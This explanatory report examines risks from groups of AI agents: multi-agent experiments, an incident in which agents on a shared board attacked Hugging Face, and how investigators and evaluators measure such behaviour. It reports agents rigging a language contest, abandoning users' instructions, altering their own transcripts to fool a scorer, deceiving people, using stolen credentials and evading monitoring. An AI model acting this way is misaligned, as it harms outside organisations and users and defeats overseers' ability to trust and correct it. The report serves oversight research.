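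With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work, blocked each other's access and disguised what they were doing. Some made their own actions look like another agent's.

Anthropic classified the endings by how the agents settled the dispute. They settled it by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if they all agreed on a way to end the conflict. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, with various models, agents realised that the others had different instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in.

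Anthropic argues that better models won't solve the problem by themselves, because neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by individual agents automatically leads to coordination. Its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace, and greater ability let them use force sooner. But Mythos 5 reached truces far more often than the older models did, so the final outcomes in this experiment did improve. The agents' behaviour before the truces supports Anthropic's claim better, since an agent can do a lot of damage before it agrees to one.

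A truce may also leave users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best. In one, the agent assigned to use Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions, even though that decision belonged to people.

Older studies likewise suggest that cooperation depends on more than ability. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents repeatedly chose between their own interests and the group's, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Groups of GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, while Gemini groups were often below 60%. In another 2024 study, the best models managing shared resources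 such as fish stocks used them up in nearly half of all cases. We can learn little about current models from these rates, but the differences between Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, which had similar abilities, suggest that a developer cannot infer cooperativeness from general test scores.

Similar agents can fail to cooperate, although some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate because the copy will probably make the same choice. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all of them do better if nobody betrays anyone. The agents could talk, and they all chose to betray each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

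### Do laboratory groups resemble real ones?

Many of these experiments put copies of one model in the same situation and gave them instructions that made trouble likely. Few people, for example, would knowingly order three agents to rewrite one program in three languages. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. We therefore can't use the 98% truce rate or the 2.4 million requests to estimate how often such outcomes will occur outside a laboratory.

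But agents could receive similar instructions in practice. A seller would naturally ask its agent to maximise profit, and employees in different departments can issue contradictory orders without knowing it. Groups with similar members are not unusual either. Hammond and colleagues point out that the strongest models are so expensive to develop that many agents are likely to run on a few of them. Some of the problems also don't depend on which agents are involved. A server that can process only six jobs will reject three out of nine, whether the requests come from copies of one agent or from different agents.

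Laboratory groups may also be safer than real ones in some respects, since their members usually have no reason to deceive each other. Anthropic tested agents that had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent about the lies, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle have found the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

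## How do investigators reconstruct what a thousand agents did?

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research had to work with whatever records the July incident had left behind, whereas researchers who run a laboratory experiment decide in advance what to record. There was far too much for them to read. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each. Even if the average were only two million, about 1,300 transcripts would fill 6.5 million pages, and someone reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need 37 years to finish.

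The investigators had six days and, according to The Indian Express, could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of model credits that OpenAI supplied for free.

### Matching messages to their authors

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries in the format agents used for messages, but most were fragments of files. Reassembling the fragments left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The investigators decoded about three-quarters of the files and inspected far fewer.

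The investigators needed to read the board and the transcripts together, because a terse message is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent that wrote it was trying to do, and a transcript shows only one agent's side of a conversation. The investigators' agents therefore searched the transcripts for the action that produced each message and for the agents that read it and acted on it.

This matching corrected some basic mistakes. The investigators had first thought that the name of the leading coordinator, who had succeeded the founder, referred to a phase of one of the group's projects. They had also been unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could confirm that it usually did.

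### Were the transcripts complete?

The investigators also used the board to check whether any transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent look for the author of each. Because the board was a separate record, a message could appear in the sample even if its author's transcript was missing.

In the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, the search found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages, the likely author of six more, and no author for the remaining one. For most of the six, the transcript ended too early or had lost some activity when the agent's computer reset. (The itemised results list seven such cases, so they seem to count one message twice.)

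METR concludes that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts show a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim than "well over 95%", because about one sample in 27 would give a result this high even if the true share were exactly 95%.

The check also counts messages, not agents, so it could easily miss agents that posted little. Fifty missing agents with ten messages each would account for less than 1% of all messages.

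During their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Of 100 messages they sampled, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators' agent could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then took 2,000 messages, narrowed them down to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for authors it had failed to find, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so the original search for signs of intrusion had missed most of it.

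Investigators relying on this set of transcripts would have counted at most 285 attackers, when about 700 agents took part. They would probably also have overestimated the share of the board's agents that joined the attack, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts for signs of an attack. In the final data, that share was about 58%.

The small set was even worse for studying how agents worked together. Suppose one agent assigns a job, another passes it on, and a third reports the result. If each message has an independent 30% chance of coming from an agent in the set, the chance that all three agents are in the set is less than 3%. If each message has a 99% chance, that rises to 97%. Agents that worked together may have been more likely to end up in the set together, which would make the difference smaller. But after the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated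 the coordination was. Cotra told The Indian Express that they learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on their last day on site.

The final set was more complete because OpenAI had searched for any agent in the evaluation that had used the board, whatever it did there. On 3 August, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue with what they had, as long as they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer. On 12 August, it invited them back to study a fuller set and shared its 30% estimate.

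### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the actions in between. The investigators filled these in from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by checking its computer's clock. If an agent saw the time t₁ and then, n steps later, the time t₂, they estimated the time of the kth step as

t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

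If the agent saw 14:00 and, 20 steps later, 14:10, the formula puts the eighth step at 14:04. The formula assumes that every step takes the same amount of time. If the third step ran a program for eight minutes, the eighth step happened more than four minutes later than the estimate.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to occur close together, so most of these tests were easy. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten where the time was estimated.

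Errors of this size hardly affect the account of how the attack grew over several hours, but they can change which agent appears to have done something first. METR notes that inaccurate times could explain why at least three agents seem to have altered their records before the agent whose method spread. Another apparent case was dated to before the board existed, and the investigators think it is a mistake.

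### Twelve searches for particular behaviour

To find out how common a behaviour was, the investigators ran a classifier sweep, in which a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read every transcript in sections and looked for that behaviour. It listed the relevant entries in each section, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote a report.

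| What the sweep looked for | What the investigators learned from it |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents did |
| Breaking into other systems on the way there | No other major target except OpenAI, on a quick reading |
| Communicating outside the main board | Agents used several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Some agents tried, none visibly succeeded |
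| Large joint projects | They had no time to read much of the analysis |
| Teams and coordination | They had no time to read much of the analysis |
| Helping peers without clear benefit to oneself | Many examples |
| Deceiving people | Some examples, mostly harmless-looking descriptions of harmful changes |
| Evading security checks | They read little of the analysis of the full set |
| Altering transcripts | Many attempts, with successes in at least 96 transcripts |
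| Manipulating written reasoning to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Warning people about what was happening | Three to six agents considered it, and none did it |

The sweeps on joint projects and teams are the most relevant to what the agents achieved together, but the investigators hardly had time to use them.

The counts also depend on how the investigators defined each behaviour. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, but earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scorer, were about 50%. An early sweep for deception found none of the altered transcripts, and a later one designed to find them missed several known cases, including the founder's. A sweep that finds nothing is therefore fairly weak evidence that nothing happened.

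### Tracing the projects

The investigators still needed to know which project each message belonged to. For every section of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. Matching the messages written with the messages read showed which agents had influenced which.

The resulting database held about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, many more than were on the board. Some were duplicates, but more were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. An analysis agent drew up 56 categories of work, and GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, assigned each message to one of them.

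Terra could not reliably distinguish attempts to deceive the scorer from attempts to alter records, so the investigators combined the two. They did this part of the work at the last minute and never checked exactly what context Terra had received for each message. The results also depended on which messages were counted. At the height of the attack, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of messages rated highly important.

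### How far to trust the AI analysts

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol even though it had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analysis was often poor. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, as saying the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

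The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories and described it as harmless. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested the first account may have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

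An analyst with this habit might also believe that agents on the board had teams, owners and deadlines because the agents wrote as if they did.

This problem affects some findings less than others. Anyone with the data can confirm that an action in a transcript produced a particular message, or that a digital signature is valid. The counts of each message type come from matching fixed text patterns, although AI agents wrote most of those patterns. Findings about motives, influence and the importance of particular messages depend much more on the model's judgement.

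METR also could not rule out that the model had lied. It noticed no lies but was not confident it would have caught them. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt says he had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysts this time but thinks this will probably change. A model from another company might have been less biased toward the agents, though it would have made its own mistakes.

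The investigators had little choice but to use AI, because they did not have time to read everything themselves. They believe careful people with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

### Missing and altered records

About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler changes and found none, and they argue that agents able to hide their changes completely would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind. That argument is reasonable, but searching the transcripts cannot rule out perfect alterations, which would leave no trace. The board could provide a partial check, since agents usually announced their successes there, but the investigators did not search it thoroughly for such announcements.

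The copy of the board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the service that hosted the board. The agents could have deleted messages before then, and the investigators had no transcripts from the days after 13 July that might have shown this. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

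Records from outside OpenAI are useful because the agents and OpenAI had less control over them. For example, Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with this.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. One, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

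OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

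In July, before the investigation began, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation would need, which was much more than the investigators received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

| What a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
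| Complete transcripts | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

Some critics argue that these terms ruled out a properly independent investigation. AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage was already gone and the investigators had only days to read the records (Fortune, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out in The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect.

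Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, objected mainly to the scope. He thinks the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably reveals more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Sen. Blumenthal's office wrote in a letter (2026) that researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts, which suggested the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis. Rep. Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested.

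METR replies that OpenAI was forthcoming, answered its questions and twice invited the investigators back with more data. METR took no payment apart from the credits. It admits that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. In its July proposal, METR had argued that a narrow early investigation can give the public basic facts sooner than a full one.

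The critics' case is strongest on what the agreement left out. If the copy of the board was sound, the sampling check is good evidence that OpenAI did not hand over a misleading selection of transcripts for the board during the week in question. No such check exists for the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July or for the agents' training.

The argument over access has continued. In November 2026, OpenAI announced new assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo Research, one of the other three, can speak to, and that OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

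## Why are the risks of groups harder to evaluate than those of one agent?

METR began its investigation after a group of agents had already broken into another company. To find such dangers before a model's release, evaluators have to set up groups of agents and observe what they do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that group tests are necessary because single-agent tests cannot predict collusion or failures that spread from one agent to another. But group tests cost far more than single-agent tests and usually give less evidence about how likely a danger is.

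### More set-ups, and more agents in each

Suppose an evaluator wants to test five models with four prompts, in groups of 10, 20, 40 and 80, and with three structures, such as a coordinator, a forum of peers and a mixture of both. That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 set-ups. The groups have 37.5 members on average, so running every set-up 20 times for 12 hours takes

240 × 20 × 12 × 37.5 = 2,160,000 agent-hours

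or nearly 250 years of work for one agent. The C compiler project cost about $3.70 per agent-hour if all 16 agents ran throughout. At that rate, this test would cost about $8 million.

Testing the same models one agent at a time, with the same prompts, repeats and hours, takes 4,800 agent-hours. The group test takes 450 times as many, because it has 12 times as many set-ups and each run has on average 37.5 times as many agents. Testing just one structure and one group size would still take 10 to 80 times as many agent-hours as testing single agents.

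The 240 set-ups also leave out groups that mix models, such as the July group, which ran on two. Ten agents can be divided among five models in 1,001 ways, counting only how many agents run on each model. For 80 agents, there are nearly two million ways.

Evaluators don't have to try every combination. If each factor had a separate effect, they could test a small share of the set-ups and estimate the rest. Some factors may hardly matter, as with the three prompts in Anthropic's game-building experiment, but others interact. In the same experiment, Anthropic found that adding agents sharply reduced the share of merged changes for the two oldest models but not for the newer ones, so an evaluator who had measured the effect of group size on one model would have made a bad prediction for another.

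The cost already affects which experiments researchers repeat. Anthropic ran its four-hour conflict between three agents 120 times per model and its four-agent discussions 400 times per model. It averaged the 12-hour game-building runs over the three prompts and reports no other repeats. The experiments most like the July case therefore provide the weakest statistical evidence.

### One history, however many agents

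An evaluator needs independent trials to estimate how often something happens. The agents on the July board read and acted on each other's posts, so they were not independent. Together, the 1,200 agents provide one observation for estimating how often such a group would attack another company.

METR could measure a great deal within that one run, such as the share of the board's established members who joined the attack, which was over 90%. But the share might not be that high in another run. If no agent had found working credentials, it might have been close to zero.

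The same problem affects tests in which nothing goes wrong. If an event never happens in n independent runs, the highest true rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent runs without the event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

After 20 uneventful group runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in seven. An evaluator who ran a single group of 1,200 agents and counted each agent as a separate trial would use the last row instead of the first, and would report an upper limit of 0.25% when the evidence supports an upper limit of 95%.

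Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs. With 80 agents working for 12 hours, that is about 287,000 agent-hours for one set-up. Small, short experiments need far fewer agent-hours, which is why the 120 episodes of Anthropic's three-agent conflict are fairly informative about that conflict.

A group can be worth more than one observation when the question is about individual behaviour, such as whether an agent gives away a password. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, then N agents provide about as much information as

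N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,200 agents are worth about 92 independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth five. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a single group, though, so this still requires several groups.

A single case can still prove that something is possible, and the July case is no longer the only one. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that in October, agents in tests by the firm Trajectory Labs set up a shared board to exchange ways of getting past the defences of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch had not verified this. The model's built-in safeguards were on, but the testers had given the agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up.

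Together with the earlier boards at OpenAI, this makes it unlikely that the July board was a freak event. But it doesn't show how often large evaluations produce a board, because people seldom publish a report when none appears. To calculate that rate, someone would also have to count the evaluations that didn't produce one.

### Effects that come late or only in large groups

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) sorts the effects of interaction by scale. Gradual shifts in meaning or behaviour arise between individual agents, coalitions form within groups and networks, and cascades spread through whole populations. A test with ten agents may show the gradual shifts but be too small to show a cascade.

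A test may also be too short. The earliest July transcripts METR studied begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. The first known messages between agents came about 20 hours later, the request that founded the main board after 26 hours, and the first access to data on a Hugging Face server after about 80 hours. A 12-hour test that started with the earliest agents would have ended before any of these events. Some agents started later than others, so an individual agent may have needed less time, but the group took days.

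When one unusual agent is enough to start something, size matters because a larger group is more likely to contain such an agent. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board. A group of 80 has a 0.8% chance of containing such an agent, and a group of 20,000 has an 86% chance. Evaluators can test many agents one at a time, estimate what fraction would set up a board, and calculate the chance for a group of any size without running a large group.

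It is harder to predict whether an activity will spread once it has started. Suppose each agent that takes it up has a 1% chance of drawing in each of the others. In a group of 80, each agent draws in an average of 0.79 others, so the activity reaches fewer than five agents on average before dying out. In a group of 160, each agent at first draws in about 1.6 others, and in roughly two runs out of three the activity spreads to about 100 agents. Tests with 10, 20, 40 and 80 agents would have produced at most a few small clusters.

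An evaluator could still have predicted this by measuring how many others each agent draws in, as well as whether the group misbehaved. The prediction would depend on the 1% staying the same as the group grows, and it might not, since each agent may read a smaller share of the posts on a crowded forum.

It isn't clear how often real groups behave like this. Evaluators could have followed the fall in merged code between 10 and 80 agents as it developed. In the flag game, however, accuracy peaked at around 16 agents, so the rising trend among smaller groups didn't predict the decline in larger ones. Neither experiment had more than 128 agents in a group, about a tenth of the number on the July board.

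### When the test itself forms a group

Evaluators usually run many copies of a test at once and treat every run as separate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which the runs were not separate. In July the institute tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left online. Later agents found and used these.

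In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. By AISI's figures, nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. If the runs were independent, the model's true rate under those conditions would be between about 11% and 35%. But AISI says the 19 actions it recorded came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. If some of the nine runs included unauthorised action only because of what an earlier agent had left behind, the rate at which agents start such activity by themselves could be much lower, while the rate for agents that can find each other's material could be higher.

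Interference between agents can also distort ordinary test scores. Suppose ten agents attempt the same task, and each has a 20% chance of solving it alone. If any agent that solves it shares the answer and the others use it, all ten pass whenever at least one solves it, which happens 89% of the time. An evaluator who believed the agents were working separately would report a single agent's success rate as 89% instead of 20%.

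Something like this seems to have happened on a little-used public wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results on a timed task that involved looking up information on the web. The investigators, who had the posts but not the agents' reasoning, could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. If it was a test, the scores partly measured the group.

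Interference is easier to fix than the other problems, because better isolation helps. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. The institute announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations. The changes were meant to protect outsiders, but they also make it more reasonable to treat runs as independent.

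Isolating the runs makes the test less realistic, since AISI had allowed internet access to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do. Evaluators who need that realism can leave a harmless, distinctive marker in one run and search the other transcripts for it. If the marker turns up, they should count all the runs that could have influenced each other as one trial, even if very few trials remain.

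### No agreed comparison

Evaluators have no common rule for deciding whether a group did something no single agent could have done. Comparing the group with a single agent and with agents working separately would provide one, but nobody requires these comparisons.

An evaluator worried about danger needs to know what a team of agents gains by working together, but most existing measures serve other purposes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) describes a measure called Relative Coordination Cost, which is how much performance a team loses to coordination as it grows, compared with a single agent. Another, the Unnecessary Path Ratio, measures redundant reasoning. Both help developers decide whether a team is wasteful.

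The framework does have useful proposals for safety. It evaluates the combined record of all agents and their messages, tests robustness by deliberately introducing faults in single agents or in the channels between them, and records whether each action broke a safety constraint. But a group can do badly without breaking any constraints. When nine agents sent permitted requests to the same server and left another idle, an evaluator counting violations would have found none. Evaluators therefore also have to measure the result for the whole group.

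The lack of a comparison with a single agent matters less after an incident. OpenAI did not need to know whether one agent could have broken into Hugging Face in order to decide to act. The comparison matters more when a developer is planning its tests, because if one agent could do everything a group can, the developer can skip testing groups.

Agreeing on a comparison would be easy, but running it can take a long time. One agent needs 40 days to match the total working time of 80 agents over 12 hours, and a developer that wants to release a model next month may not wait that long.

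### What developers and institutes test

A survey of evaluations for groups of agents, written for a college class and citing nothing later than 2025, found 32 papers. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, about half measured conflict, and only five measured collusion. All five collusion papers used party games such as Werewolf, in which players belong to secret teams. Players in these games are supposed to deceive each other, so the games can show that agents are able to collude but are poor evidence about whether they would do so elsewhere.

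Few of the papers dealt with the dangers that developers' safety policies cover. Three measured persuasion, one the ability to operate independently, and one AI research. The survey found no papers on most of the other dangers, such as biological weapons. One person classified the papers, after using an OpenAI model to narrow 500 search results down to 85, so the survey probably missed some.

Researchers have since filled part of the gap. The 2026 pricing experiments study collusion in a setting much closer to real use than a party game. AISI has also published research on groups. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring agents one at a time became less likely to catch any attacker as more attackers worked together.

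Another approach is to test one agent among many others. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports a hackathon experiment in which a coding agent had to fix a bug and keep an access token secret. On a forum, 24 other agents demanded the token and asked the agent to run an untrusted program in exchange for help. In 181 trials, agents gave up the token 15% of the time and ran the untrusted program 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%.

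This design avoids the counting problem because each trial tests only one agent. However, most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, so the 15% is not typical of the nine models. The experimenters also arranged the pressure themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a group would start demanding secrets on its own.

Developers' routine tests still focus on single models. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were combining automated tests with specialists who try to get past a model's safeguards in November 2026. That month, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Much of the discussion is therefore still about testing one model for longer. Anthropic presented its August experiments with groups as a way to start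 discussion of the risks, not as a test that a model must pass before release.

Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are policies that set levels of ability at which a developer has to take extra precautions. They generally set these levels for a model, which leaves unclear how many instances to count. If a thousand instances can break into a well-defended company together but no single instance can, readers could disagree about whether the model has reached the level. A framework could settle this by stating the number of instances and the total budget to which each level applies.

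Outside testers also have trouble getting access to models. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister confirms that AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. But in September, the institute had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. To test groups of agents, outsiders also need permission to use a model very heavily. METR needed OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million just to analyse the July transcripts.

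Evaluation standards are at an early stage. IEEE SA's *Development of Evaluation Techniques for Multi-Agent Systems* invites companies and universities to help develop methods, but it focuses mainly on whether groups can solve new scientific and technical problems.

### Is a group just another scaffold?

One could argue that groups don't need separate tests. Developers already test a model with different scaffolds (the software around it), because tools and memory change what it can do. A program that starts several instances and passes messages between them could count as one more scaffold. On this view, a lone agent with the whole group's budget, good notes and permission to retry can do whatever the group can. A thorough test of that agent would set an upper limit on the group's abilities, and evaluators would not need to test the 240 set-ups.

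This works well for tasks that one agent can do step by step. A lone agent could probably have built the C compiler, and lone agents did at least as well as teams on many questions and on crafting in Minecraft. It also works for groups in which a coordinator uses subagents much like any other tool. Anthropic notes that agents already work together efficiently in this way but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Some abilities a group would need, such as planning to sabotage a research project, can also show up in a test of one agent.

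Even for these tasks, evaluators can't assume the limit holds. In the contest to speed up software for an AMD chip, the team beat the solo agent at equal cost. That was apparently one run of each, but it is enough reason for developers to test a few groups before relying on single-agent results, and to add a margin for what a group might gain.

No safety margin applied to a single agent's result is large enough to cover a group when the rules stop a lone agent from succeeding whatever its budget, as they did in the July experiments on the scorer. A lone agent would have learned nothing from submitting its work, so it would have failed. Evaluators relying on that result would have set the limit for the group at zero, although the group succeeded.

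Evaluators also can't infer much about what agents will do from a limit on what they can do. An agent tested alone never receives stolen credentials from a peer or a request to give up its task for the others. METR thinks that agents on the board may have interpreted such requests as instructions, and in the AE Studio experiment, pressure from other agents made the agents under test much more likely to reveal a secret. A developer can avoid this problem by assuming that every instance will do the worst it is capable of, but then the developer can no longer cite a model's good behaviour in single-agent tests as a reason to release it.

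The idea of a limit fails completely when the harm requires no dangerous ability. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2026) argues that a network can get out of control even if every model in it complies with the rules. In a mild example, Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue with requests. An evaluator could have given a single agent the whole group's budget and seen nothing worse than too many requests.
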